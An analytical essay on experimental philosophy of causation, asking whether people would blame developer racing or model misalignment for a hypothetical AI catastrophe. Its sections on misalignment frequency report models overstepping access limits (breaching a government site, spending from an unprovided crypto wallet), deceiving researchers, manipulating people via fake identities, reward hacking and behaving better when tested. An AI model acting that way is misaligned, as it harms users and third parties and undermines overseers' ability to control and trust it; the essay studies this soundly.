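In *Causation, Norms, and Omissions*, Clarke, Shepherd and colleagues tested this with a story in which two drivers collide at a junction. Greta has a green light, while Rachel has a red light but isn't paying attention.

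Each of the 587 participants read a statement that something one driver did was "one of the causes" of the collision. The researchers chose this wording because it leaves room for other causes. Average agreement was 5.96 for Rachel and 3.30 for Greta, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Some participants had also read that many things caused the collision. Others had read this and a reminder that the collision would not have happened if the driver in the statement had acted differently. Neither prompt made a detectable difference.

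So most people did not answer as Lewis would have, but about 38 per cent agreed at least slightly that Greta was one of the causes. Clarke and colleagues allow that others may have thought so too but not said it because it would have seemed to blame her.

It also made no difference whether the statement said a driver drove into the junction or did not stop. If the same is true of companies, an inquiry can describe racing as either an early release or a failure to finish the tests without changing how people judge it.

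Like the assistant in the pen story, Greta did nothing wrong, so people who refuse to call her a cause might still call a malfunctioning AI system one.

### Causal judgements without selection

Woodward, in *What Explains Causal Selection?* (2025), thinks Lewis was half right. Some correct causal judgements involve no selection. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Suzy's rock broke the bottle regardless of how often she throws rocks or whether she has permission. Similarly, whether a poison killed a particular person does not depend on how many other people take it.

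The same is true of AI systems. Suppose criminals use the released system to cause a catastrophe one day before the system would have caused the same catastrophe by pursuing its hidden aim. The misalignment did not cause this catastrophe, no matter how rare or serious a malfunction it was. Norms may influence which of several causes people pick, but they can't make something a cause if it played no part.

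Woodward also doubts Lewis's view that a single egalitarian concept of cause lies behind every judgement that involves no selection. For example, how much racing raises the risk of catastrophe overall is a different causal question from how much it does so by shortening tests. He also thinks selection is more orderly than Lewis supposed. People often select a cause to answer a definite question, such as which condition it would be best to change, and once they have specified the question, an answer can be right or wrong. On this view, "Was misalignment a cause?" and "Was misalignment *the* cause?" are both good questions, but only the second requires norms to answer.

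Woodward expects that people who pick one condition as the cause because it is rarer will often agree that the other also caused the outcome. Most participants in the collision study did not say that Greta was also a cause. Perhaps rules affect people's judgments differently than rarity does, and blame is an obvious possible reason.

### Four ways blame could come in

Someone who reads about the AI catastrophe in a newspaper might say that racing caused it. Psychologists and philosophers have offered at least four accounts of how blame or responsibility might explain this judgment.

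In *Causation, Norm Violation, and Culpable Control*, Alicke, Rose and Bloom (2011) hold that people automatically evaluate almost everything other people do, and that these evaluations intrude on their other judgements. On this account, the reader disapproves of the managers, wants to blame them, and so makes the mistake of exaggerating how much the racing contributed.

The philosopher Julia Driver suggests that people may know that both conditions were causes but leave one out because the question seems to be about blame, and mentioning that cause would give the wrong impression. The reader may therefore believe that misalignment was also a cause but leave it out to avoid seeming to excuse the managers.

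For the psychologists Samland and Waldmann, the question "Did racing cause the catastrophe?" is ambiguous. It can be about how the catastrophe came about or who should be held responsible for it. The reader has understood it the second way and may have answered it correctly.

Sytsma treats the ordinary concept of causation as partly normative, much like the concept of responsibility. If that is right, racing was the cause in the ordinary sense as long as the managers were the ones responsible. The reader has then neither made a mistake nor answered a different question.

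These accounts have different implications for a public inquiry. If Alicke and colleagues are right, its members should try to correct for their anger at the managers. If Driver is right, or Samland and Waldmann are, an engineer who names misalignment as the cause and a prosecutor who names racing might agree about everything that happened. If Sytsma is right, they probably disagree about responsibility, and more facts about how the system worked may not settle that disagreement.

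### A forbidden drug that worked

Hitchcock and Knobe used the machine story and one other to rule out blame. The other is set in a hospital, where a person breaks a rule but the outcome is good.

An intern wants to give a drug to a patient with kidney problems and needs signatures from the pharmacist and the attending doctor. The pharmacist checks that the drug is in stock and signs. The hospital forbids using the drug for kidney problems because it can have very dangerous side effects, but the doctor signs anyway. The patient recovers and has no side effects.

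The 3,422 people in the study with the two wires also read this story. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave an average of 3.9 to the statement that the doctor's decision caused the recovery and 2.5 to the same statement about the pharmacist's decision. Nobody can be to blame for a recovery, so Hitchcock and Knobe conclude that breaking a norm can affect causal judgements even when blame is not involved.

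However, 3.9 is just below the middle of the scale, so on average participants did not agree that the doctor's decision caused the recovery. They only rejected the idea less firmly. *Cause and Norm* gives higher averages for professional philosophers, 5.3 and 3.5, but it gives the same figures for the two wires, so one pair may be a copying error.

The two decisions also differed in ways unrelated to the rule. The pharmacist only had to check a shelf, while the doctor had to judge whether the drug was suitable, so the doctor's decision might have seemed more important even if the hospital had no policy. People can be responsible for good outcomes as well as bad ones, so Sytsma could say that participants were giving the doctor some credit. The story is therefore better evidence against an explanation based on blame than against one based on responsibility.

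Both views have more trouble explaining an experiment by Tobias Gerstenberg and Thomas Icard, which Woodward describes. Participants watched animations in which two balls each had to get past a blocker to knock a third ball through a gate. When both balls were needed and both got through, participants overwhelmingly said that the third ball went through the gate because of the ball that was usually blocked. They had no obvious person to blame. But this experiment was about rarity, and blame might still explain why people pick those who break rules.

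### The smoker without a green cap

In *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias*, Güver and Kneer (2025) studied rules unrelated to the harm. In one of their stories, Mark is smoking at a music festival when Lauren, who runs the stage effects, launches coloured powder over the crowd. Neither knows the powder can burn. Mark's cigarette ignites it, and several people are injured.

In one version, the festival has banned smoking. In another, it has asked everyone to wear a green cap to try to break a world record, and Mark doesn't wear his. Participants who read about the cap rated Mark as more of a cause of the injuries than participants who read about no rule did. They also blamed him more, and across two similar experiments the difference in blame statistically accounted for the difference in causal ratings.

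This is a problem for Hitchcock and Knobe's theory as well as for Sytsma's. If people judge an abnormal event by imagining a normal one in its place, they should imagine Mark in a green cap and notice that the powder still catches fire. Güver and Kneer doubt that many participants thought the cap would have made a difference, but they did not ask.

In another experiment, participants compared a man who broke the rule with one who was under no rule. When the rule was about caps, more than 80 per cent gave both men the same causal rating, which suggests that they saw the cap as irrelevant once they thought about it. When the rule was about smoking, about two-thirds still gave different ratings, and on average they rated the rule-breaker as more of a cause. Güver and Kneer favour the view that blame biases causal judgement, but accept that the smoking result challenges it. The result may reflect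 a persistent bias, or people may really think that breaking a relevant rule matters to causation.

There is also evidence for Samland and Waldmann's account. Their *Highlighting the Causal Meaning of Causal Test Questions* reports that norms no longer influenced causal judgements when participants learned the causal facts from a series of trials. Perhaps the trials made it clear that the question was about how the effect came about, but they could also have made people pay less attention to the rule.

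### Telling blame from normality

In the AI scenario, racing is the conduct of a company and misalignment is a fault in an AI system. People can sue a company, boycott it and resent its managers, but they can't do much of this to an AI system. They may rate racing higher as a cause because it seems less normal to them or just because the company is easier to blame, and comparing the two ratings can't show which reason applies.

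A better method is to change one fact and see whether people rate racing differently. Suppose researchers discover after the catastrophe that half of all such systems have dangerous hidden aims, which nobody could have known at the time. The discovery doesn't make the managers' behaviour any worse, so if people are rating blame, their rating of racing should stay the same. But on the single scale, racing becomes a stronger cause, because misalignment now seems more normal.

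Hindsight could spoil this test. Güver and Kneer found that people thought an accident easier to foresee once they knew it had happened. Researchers would therefore need to ask participants what the managers could have foreseen, and only then tell the participants about the catastrophe.

The views differ more if either racing or misalignment alone would have been enough to cause the catastrophe. A rule against racing should then make racing less of a cause on the single scale, but more of a cause if the choice is blame. Icard and colleagues found the drop that the scale predicts when Billy broke a rule by entering a room, which is probably the best evidence that blame isn't the whole explanation. A study could repeat the comparison with a company in Billy's place.

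A study could test Sytsma's view against that of Alicke and colleagues by adding a fault unrelated to the catastrophe, such as filing the company's accounts late. The table shows what each view predicts for the rating of racing.

| Change to the story | Single scale of normality | Blame as a bias (Alicke and colleagues) | Responsibility (Sytsma) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment turns out to be common, and the managers could not have known | Rises | Stays about the same | Stays about the same |
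| Either condition was enough, and a rule now forbids racing | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| The company also filed its accounts late | Stays the same | Rises | Stays the same |

Testing Driver's account or Samland and Waldmann's requires changing the question instead. Participants could first say who was to blame and then, separately, how the catastrophe came about. If either account is right, far more of them should then accept misalignment as a cause alongside racing. The prompts in the collision study did not test this, because participants were told that there were many causes but not that the question wasn't about blame.

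Some people may pick misalignment because it is rare, just as participants picked the ball that was usually blocked, while others may pick racing because they are angry with the managers. A poll that asked both groups to name "the cause" would then mix judgments about what was unusual with judgments about who is to blame.

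## Whether racing is usual and misalignment unusual

People who call misalignment the cause because it is rare rely on two factual claims, that AI developers usually race and that their systems are seldom dangerously misaligned. Whether each claim is true depends on the reference class, just as a runner who is slow for an Olympic team may be fast for a village club.

Racing is also harder to observe than speed, because it requires both inadequate safety work and fear of rivals. Anyone counting cases therefore has to know how much testing a release needed and why the managers did less. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives a definition that is easier to meet, in which racing involves a willingness to sacrifice "some amount of safety" for a competitive advantage. By that standard, almost any company that releases a product when its safety team could still do more is racing.

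### Racing among the leading developers

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, work fast. In September 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and then two more GPT-6 models, and it was preparing GPT-6.1 Astra for October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, called this "breakneck speed". But a company that has automated many of its tests can release models quickly without skipping any tests.

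There is better evidence that safety work is falling behind. In October 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that recent progress in AI had "outpaced several practices used to manage risk". But that covers only half of the definition. Safety practices can fall behind because nobody knows how to improve them fast enough. A developer that knows they have fallen behind and releases its system anyway is racing only if it would have held back without a rival.

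In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, the economists Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model competing firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Putting resources into speed improves a firm's chance of building artificial general intelligence first, while putting them into safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays the technology. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

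When the number of firms passes a certain threshold, they keep racing even though each would expect the technology's arrival to leave it worse off. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so the firm may as well try to win.

If the model fits the industry, firms in this position ordinarily race, which would support the comparison with oxygen. But the study contains no data on how often real companies cut their tests. It also assumes that resources spent on speed can't be spent on safety, and its results are sensitive to assumptions of this kind. In an earlier model, Polborn (2025), one of the same three economists, found that the danger arises once there are at least two competitors, but that adding more makes them less reckless.

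The developers themselves say that competition puts pressure on them. *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), from the Chinese-language site 凤凰网, relays an essay in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argue that shared safety standards would stop more cautious companies from falling behind. But companies under pressure to cut corners don't necessarily cut them, and these companies might gain from the rules they ask for. The Chicago economists point out that firms may support regulation because it frees them from matching their rivals' speed.

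### Whether competition rewards alignment

In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, Will Rinehart (2026) argues that competition has had the opposite effect. He accepts that companies are under pressure to release new models, but thinks this pressure has also given them strong reasons to build better alignment tools. His main example is Petri, an AI agent that puts another model through realistic conversations to try to draw out deception, sabotage and other misbehaviour. A separate model then scores the results. Misalignment scores fell sharply during 2025 for models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

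This is evidence about models, not about how their developers behaved. A company could improve its alignment methods and still cut short the tests on a particular release. Falling scores also don't show that competition caused them to fall. xAI had the same competitors, yet Rinehart himself says it was "a different story altogether".

Rinehart's argument works best for faults that customers notice. An assistant that ignores instructions is a bad product, so a company that fixes it should gain customers. But customers wouldn't notice the scenario's hidden aim until it was too late, so a rival that spent three months looking for such an aim would have a safer product that seemed no better to them.

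OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence against the claim that developers always race. The company confirmed the decision in September 2026, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*). Gangwar, citing a Wall Street Journal report, writes that in internal tests the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI tested the model enough to find the misalignment, and then chose not to release it.

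But the same decision is a problem for anyone who blames misalignment on the grounds that it is rare. It shows that a leading developer sometimes holds back and that a model weeks from its planned release can be badly misaligned.

### One developer at different times

A company can also be compared with its own past. In 2025, people testing OpenAI's o3 model reportedly had days for work that had taken six months with GPT-4. A year later, OpenAI was describing delays.

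OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* in August 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face and early signs had suggested that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to release, and its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. It wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone added roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covered. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI later disclosed that in September it had also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable model, and that this had hurt its competitive position.

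Other evidence from the same months points the other way. OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might have reached its "Critical" level for hacking ability, and by 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it was confident that Astra had. It launched the model that month with stronger safeguards. Whether OpenAI was racing depends on whether those few weeks were enough to make the safeguards adequate, which the dates don't show.

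Suppose OpenAI cut its planned tests short in December 2026 and a catastrophe followed. Cutting the tests short would be unusual compared with OpenAI's conduct since August, but it might look ordinary compared with what people reported in 2025. The verdict depends on how far back the comparison goes, as it did for the historians who disagreed about Hitler.

The recent months may deserve less weight because OpenAI slowed down after an embarrassing incident and may speed up again. Anthropic's conduct is some evidence that developers also slow down without such an incident. 凤凰网 reports that the company delayed the initial training of a new generation of models by six weeks, without a safety incident prompting it. But a single delay doesn't establish a habit, and Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause even if its rivals did not.

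### Aircraft and reactors

Racing looks much more unusual when AI is compared with aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* recommends "safety cases", structured arguments about risk, backed by evidence, that other safety-critical industries already use. OpenAI treats them as an "aspirational north star" and doubts that AI developers can yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, similarly contrasts nuclear facilities, which fall into hazard categories that each have their own required safeguards, with AI, where a handful of developers write their own rules.

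These are facts about what the industries require, but people don't always do what is required, as with the professors and the pens. To show that racing is unusual in aviation, someone would have to find out how often aircraft makers skimp on safety work for fear of a rival. Boeing, for example, developed the 737 MAX under pressure to match a new Airbus model, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, but one case doesn't show how often this happens. Operators of nuclear power stations may seldom race simply because they gain little by opening before their neighbours.

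Anyone who uses aviation to judge racing should also use it to judge misalignment. Airliners seldom enter service with a hidden fault that could make them crash, so a misaligned system would be unusual by that standard too. The comparison therefore makes both racing and misalignment look abnormal without showing which is more so. The World Food Authority in the famine example did not have this problem, because droughts were common in the countries it used for comparison.

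### Three ways to count misalignment

Whether misalignment is unusual depends on whether one counts the models that ever misbehave, the tasks in which a model misbehaves, or the occasions when misbehaviour does serious harm.

By October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its models, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes several. One model got past the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Another found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and made a payment from it. In both cases, the model's written reasoning included doubts about whether the action was allowed or ethical, but the model went ahead.

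Nineteen cases would be about one in 50 if OpenAI's models had carried out 1,000 tasks, but about one in 500,000 if they had carried out ten million. The cases show that misalignment happens, but estimating how often requires the number of tasks.

The count is probably too low as well. OpenAI learned of many of these cases only months later, and before the summer of 2026 its monitoring did not cover every run in which a model used tools. The number of published cases also depends on the company's disclosure policy. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covered the first reports under a new disclosure framework. The list could therefore grow because OpenAI has become more open, even if its models have not become worse.

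Even if we knew the number of tasks, the answer would depend on the measure. Suppose a developer gives three of its models the same test tasks. Two misbehave in 3 per cent of the tasks, and the third misbehaves in 40 per cent.

Misbehaviour is then unusual per task for the first two models but fairly common for the third. If people count models instead, misbehaviour is universal, because all three misbehave at least sometimes. Even a low rate per task makes misbehaviour likely over many tasks. If every task carries an independent 3 per cent chance of misbehaviour, the chance of at least one case in 100 tasks is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent.

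The rate at which a model misbehaves in tests is not a reliable estimate of the rate in ordinary use. A test may give the model more opportunity to misbehave than most customers do, which would make the test rate too high. But if the model behaves better when it can tell it is being tested, the test rate will be too low.

Misbehaviour is not confined to OpenAI's models. According to a news story reposted by Rep. Lieu's office, the UK institute found that Anthropic's Mythos model had created fake online identities to pressure people into approving malicious code. The way developers train models also gives reason to expect such behaviour. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, quoted by Forlini, argues that when a scoring program fails to detect cheating, it rewards the model anyway, which makes cheating more likely next time. If he is right, this kind of training regularly produces some misalignment.

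Serious harm is much rarer. Taking hospital data without permission is a breach, but far from a catastrophe. A fault can be present in nearly every model and still seldom do much damage, just as nearly all large programs have bugs but few bugs kill anyone.

### Comparing like with like

Describing either condition more narrowly makes it look rarer. Imagine 200 AI model releases. In 120, the developer hurried in some way because of a rival. In 190, the model at some point did something its developer did not intend. On these figures, misalignment is more common, so the argument from rarity favours racing as the cause.

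A defender of the argument will reply that most of those 190 models did nothing worse than give silly answers. Suppose only 6 had a dangerous hidden aim. Comparing those 6 with all 120 cases of racing would be unfair, because it would count every kind of hurry but only the worst kind of misalignment. If only 40 developers dropped a test meant to find dangerous aims, the fair comparison is 40 to 6. Misalignment is still the rarer condition, but by a much smaller margin.

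The descriptions can also become too narrow. Suppose that in just one release, the developer dropped a test that would have found a dangerous aim in the model. Then "dropping a test that would have found this model's aim" and "having an aim that the dropped test would have found" each happened once. They are equally rare because each description includes the other.

The rate of serious harm is also a poor measure of how common misalignment is, because it counts only the misalignment that leads to disaster. Racing seldom leads to disaster either, so it is unfair to count every instance of racing but only the harmful instances of misalignment.

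The table shows whether misalignment is more unusual than racing under each combination. The last column uses the measure closest to the scenario, the share of released models that have a dangerous hidden aim.

| Racing judged against | Models that ever misbehave | Misbehaviour per task | Serious harm per task | Models with a dangerous hidden aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | No | Unclear | Yes, but the comparison is unfair | Probably |
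| OpenAI since August 2026 | No | Unclear | Probably, but the comparison is unfair | Unclear |
| Aviation and nuclear power | No | Unclear | Probably, but the comparison is unfair | Unclear |

The answer in the top row is "probably" for two reasons. Reports of shortened tests, the speed of releases and the pressure that developers describe make it likely that a fair share of frontier releases involve some racing, and no one has yet reported a released model with a hidden aim as dangerous as the one in the scenario. Misbehaviour per task is unclear in every row because there is no total number of tasks to compare with OpenAI's 19 cases. Even with that total, the rate would be only a rough guide, because racing is counted by release rather than by task.

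Even the entry in the top right corner is less secure than it looks. Developers find hidden aims mainly by testing for them. If racing often leads them to cut tests short, they will miss some of those aims, and misalignment will seem rarer than it is. The argument from rarity depends on racing being common, but the more common racing is, the less anyone can infer from the small number of dangerous aims that developers have found.

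### Records that would help

To measure racing, investigators would need a record of every frontier release, including those that developers delayed or cancelled. The record should list the tests that the developer planned, the tests it finished and the reasons for any change, preferably from documents that managers wrote at the time. Outside experts would also have to judge whether each plan was adequate, because a developer that always planned too few tests would never appear to race by this measure.

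To measure misalignment, developers would have to publish the number of tasks and the number of incidents, with the incidents graded on a common scale of seriousness. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* cautions that its monitoring can miss problems and flag legitimate activity, so counting automatic warnings would not be enough, and people would have to check a sample of both flagged and unflagged tasks. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) notes that some failures appear only in ordinary use, so some of the data would have to come from there.

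Independent testers could look for hidden aims directly by giving released models the full tests that their developers may have skipped. If they also tested models from developers that did not hurry, they would learn whether racing makes misalignment more likely. This matters because when one condition helps to produce the other, the less normal one is not always the stronger cause.

There are few frontier models to test, so even perfect tests would leave some doubt. If testers examined 20 models and found no dangerous aims, the true rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, because at that rate all 20 would be free of them about one time in 20. Misalignment would still clearly be rarer than racing if records showed that developers had raced in 12 of the 20 releases. But if they had raced in only two, nobody could say with confidence which was rarer.

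## What people choose when frequency and rules conflict

Even perfect records of racing and misalignment would not show which one people would choose as the cause. If racing were common but forbidden, and misalignment rare, people judging by frequency would tend to choose misalignment, while those judging by the rule would tend to choose racing. The original pen experiment did not test frequency against rules, but later experiments varied how often people did something separately from whether a rule forbade it.

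### Habits and customs

An act can be usual for a group or usual for the person who does it. Sytsma, Livengood and Rose (2012), in *Two types of typicality*, illustrate the difference with a hypothetical university where 90 per cent of philosophy professors almost never smoke during seminar breaks and the other 10 per cent almost always do. When one of the smokers lights a cigarette during a break, the act is unusual for the group but usual for that professor.

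They expected customs to make little difference to causal judgements, because people rarely accept "everybody was doing it" as an excuse. But they thought a person's own habit would make them seem more of a cause. A person who jaywalks every day is more likely to cause an accident eventually than one who does it once, and so seems more responsible when an accident happens.

They tested this by rewriting the pen story. In one study, 151 people read that professors and assistants both usually took pens, or that only one of the two groups did. Only the assistants had permission. What each group usually did had no detectable effect on how far people agreed that Professor Smith or the assistant caused the problem. The same was true for another 183 people whose stories did not mention permission. An earlier study by Craig Roxborough and Jill Cumby had suggested that usual behavior does matter,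 but it relied on comparing its own participants with the 18 in the original experiment, who were students in another country.

Habits did affect the judgments of a further 216 people, who read how often Smith and the assistant, now called John, each took pens. They agreed more strongly that a man had caused the problem if he took pens regularly. In one version, Smith broke the rule but rarely took pens, while John had permission and took them all the time. People rated John as more of a cause than Smith, so his habit outweighed Smith's breach of the rule.

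That story was flawed because hours passed before the receptionist needed a pen, and a man who takes one almost every time he walks by might have taken several by then. Sytsma and colleagues removed the delay and gave the new story to 198 people. Habits still raised the ratings, but the clearest case of a habit outweighing a rule comes from the flawed version. In their largest study, 760 people each read one of 16 versions that described both habits and customs, and again only the habits affected the ratings.

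### A developer that always races

On Hart and Honoré's account, racing could not explain the catastrophe for the developer that had rushed all twenty of its releases. But if people judge developers as they judged Smith and John, they will see racing as more of a cause because this developer always raced, whether or not its competitors also raced.

That isn't unreasonable. If each rushed release had an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, a single release would probably not cause one, but the chance of at least one catastrophe in twenty releases would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. The habit of rushing helps to explain why this developer had a catastrophe at all, though not why it came with the twentieth release.

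But the jaywalking argument only applies to people who could be expected to know their habit was dangerous. After nineteen harmless releases, the managers might have had some excuse for thinking theirs was safe.

These results also fit poorly with the theory that people judge causes on a single scale of normality, which implies that habit makes an act more normal and so less of a cause. The theory fits judgments about objects better, since people who watched balls knock one another through a gate picked the ball that was usually blocked. Perhaps a fault in a machine seems more of a cause when it is rare, while a person's conduct seems more of a cause when it is habitual. If so, a rare hidden aim and a long record of racing would each look like a cause, and frequency would not favour misalignment as clearly as Hart and Honoré's account suggests.

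### Keeping the rules and dropping frequency

In *Following the FAD*, Livengood, Sytsma and Rose propose dropping statistical norms from theories of how people choose causes and keeping only prescriptive ones. The FAD, or "folk attribution desideratum", requires that a theory of causation agree with what ordinary people say about particular cases.

In the main story, a company's computer has become unstable and crashes if two people log in at once. Until someone repairs it, the company lets employees log in only from the ground floor. Lauren logs in from the ground floor at the same moment as Jane logs in from the second floor, and the computer crashes. Seventy-two people rated the statement that Jane caused the crash at an average of 5.21 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the same statement about Lauren at 2.42.

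Another 71 people rated the case without the policy and gave both women an average of 2.70. The rule had apparently raised Jane's rating rather than lowered Lauren's. Without a rule, people tended to deny that either woman caused the crash, even though it would not have happened without both of them.

To test frequency, Livengood and colleagues took Jane out of the story and made the computer crash if anyone logged in. Each of their 269 participants read one of five versions, in which Lauren often logged in, Lauren rarely did, employees in general often did, employees in general rarely did, or frequency was not mentioned. Before the participants learned of any rule, their average ratings of Lauren as the cause ranged from 2.36 to 2.96 across the versions. After they read that she had no permission to log in, the averages ranged from 5.56 to 6.02. Frequency made no notable difference at either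 stage.

Lauren's own habits did not matter here, although John's did in the pen story. Perhaps people thought it was greedy or careless to take pens all the time but saw nothing wrong with often logging in to a computer at work.

Livengood and colleagues suggest treating whatever the rules allow as normal, rather than whatever is frequent. On this view, people would tend to deny that racing caused the catastrophe if the managers were free to stop the tests, even if no other developer had ever raced. They would call racing a cause if a rule required the tests, even if every developer raced.

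The proposal is about human agents, and the paper extends it to machines only tentatively. The paper also questions one of the experiments that seem to show an effect of frequency, in which Alex needed heads on a coin flip and a high enough total on two dice to win a game. Participants judged whether Alex won "because of" the coin, which may be easier to accept than that the coin "caused" the win. The paper reports that 60 people, asked whether the computer crashed *because* Lauren logged in, gave an average rating of 4.03, compared with 2.70 for the statement that she *caused* the crash. An inquiry might therefore find more agreement that a catastrophe happened because of racing than that racing caused it.

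### A rule-breaker against a faulty machine

Some participants also rated the computer as a cause. Comparing a person who broke a rule with a machine that had a fault is closer to the AI scenario than the pen story is. The table gives the average ratings for 54 people who read about the company's policy and 62 who did not.

| Story | Lauren | Jane | The computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy forbids Jane to log in where she does | 1.54 | 4.98 | 5.24 |
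| There is no policy | 2.74 | 2.56 | 6.44 |

Without the policy, people rated the computer as much more of a cause than either woman, but with the policy, Jane's rating came close to the computer's.

When each participant rated only one candidate, the policy made an even bigger difference. With the policy, Jane averaged 4.94 and the computer 3.17. Without it, Jane averaged 2.38 and the computer 4.85. These averages come from small, separate groups, but they suggest that people's answers depend partly on whether they compare the candidates.

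If people treat a hidden aim like the unstable computer, they will blame misalignment when no rule required the tests. If a rule did require them, people could blame racing as much as misalignment, or more. But the company in the story already knew about the computer's fault, and the researchers did not vary how often such computers crashed. If the fault had been very rare, people might still have blamed it more than Jane, even with a rule in place.

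### Learning from cases instead of stories

People who read about a catastrophe may judge its cause differently from people who have watched many AI releases. In *Demoralizing causation*, Danks, Rose and Machery suspected that moral norms matter less when people learn about causes from experience.

Sixty-three students were told about Jones, who wants to kill his neighbour's rare orchids because they could lead to a cure for cancer. Jones injects a liquid into a hose that waters some of the plants. He thinks it is poison, but it might be fertiliser or water. The students saw 48 cases, one at a time, each showing whether a plant had received the liquid and whether it died or flowered. They then rated the liquid's effect from −100 to +100. They did the same for a morally neutral story about a plant that might cause a rash.

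The pattern in the cases strongly affected the ratings, but Jones's wickedness had no detectable effect. The researchers got the same result from 48 students who read about an executive sabotaging another company's cancer research.

They then gave the stories about Jones and the rash to 191 other people, with a one-sentence summary in place of the 48 cases. This time the moral story raised the ratings. When most of the exposed plants had died, or most of the exposed people had a rash, the average ratings on a scale from −10 to +10 were 6.15 for Jones's liquid and 4.31 for the plant. When only a few had, the averages were 0.50 and −1.90. The ratings also differed in the condition meant to use the words "about half", but the neutral story in the published materials repeats the "few" wording, so that comparison is unreliable.

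An engineer who has followed dozens of releases might therefore be less influenced by a broken rule than someone who reads about one release in a newspaper. But the students judged how strongly one thing tends to produce another, rather than choosing between two necessary conditions. The experiments could also have missed a small effect. Danks and colleagues calculated that the chance of detecting one was 80 per cent with 63 students and 68 per cent with 48. Nobody will have watched dozens of AI catastrophes, so even the engineer will have to rely on a report of this one.

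### Breaking a pointless rule

The managers might say the rule they broke was a bad one. Güver and Kneer (2023), in *Causation and the Silly Norm Effect*, tested whether that would make a difference. In their story, Mark is rollerblading on a path when a cat jumps out in front of a woman walking ahead of him. She steps aside to avoid it, and Mark crashes into her.

Each of 220 participants read one of four versions: the path had no rules, it was closed to skaters, skaters had to wear a helmet, or skaters had to wear a grey T-shirt. Mark wore a blue T-shirt and no helmet. Compared with the version without rules, the ban on skating raised people's ratings of Mark as a cause by 1.50 standard deviations, the helmet rule by 0.65 and the T-shirt rule by 0.78. Researchers usually call a difference of 0.8 large. In a second experiment with 284 people, the figures were 1.62, 0.77 and 0.58, in the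 same order.

People in the second experiment also said, before they read about the crash, whether Mark could have foreseen an accident. The helmet and T-shirt rules made no detectable difference to their answers, so they did not seem to think that breaking these rules showed Mark was careless about accidents.

Suppose a law forbids companies to release AI models on Fridays, a company releases one on a Friday, and a catastrophe follows. Waiting until Monday would not have prevented the catastrophe, but people might still see the company as more of a cause because it broke the law. If so, the public's choice of racing as the cause would be poor evidence that a safety rule was sensible. But the ban on skating had about twice the effect of the pointless rules, so people do seem to care whether a rule is related to the harm.

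A defender of the single scale can object that people reading the helmet and T-shirt versions imagined Mark obeying the rule by staying off the path. Those versions said that he was "thus not allowed to be on the path", and he would not have hit anyone if he had stayed off it. The objection is weaker for the festival story about the green cap, because smoking without a cap broke no rule about where Mark could be, and the silly rule raised his rating there too.

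### Who acted last

In the AI scenario, the managers break the rule by racing, and they also act before the AI system does the harm. Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues (2014), in *The good, the bad, and the timely*, studied the effect of order with a story about Alice and Zoe, whose company's computer sends out an empty email if both are logged in at once. Neither knows this. Each of 1,283 people read one version of the story and said whether Alice, Zoe, both or neither caused the outcome, or that they weren't sure.

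When the women logged in at the same time and nobody broke a rule, 81.5 per cent of people chose both women. When one logged in half an hour after the other, between 40 and 48 per cent chose only the later one. So if order were all that mattered, people should lean towards the AI system.

In other versions, the company let only Alice log in during the morning, so that somebody was always free to answer the phone. When Zoe broke this rule by logging in first, 62.7 per cent of people chose Zoe alone, 14.7 per cent chose Alice alone and 20.6 per cent chose both. Zoe's earlier breach mattered more to most people than who acted last, even though the rule had nothing to do with emails.

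This gives some support to those who expect people to choose racing. But Alice followed the rules and her actions were ordinary, whereas in the AI case the system does something its developer never intended. The story also didn't include how often either woman logged in, and Reuter and colleagues accept that people may have assumed breaking the rule was unusual.

The system's hidden aim came before the racing, and its harmful act came after. People asked about the act may therefore be more inclined to choose the system as the cause than people asked about the aim.

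Reuter and colleagues also varied the outcome. When nobody had broken a rule, 11.1 per cent of people said that neither woman caused the computer to send an empty email, but 43.2 per cent said that neither caused it to delete important customer emails. If the managers broke no rule, many people might likewise say that nobody caused the catastrophe.

### From colleagues to companies and AI systems

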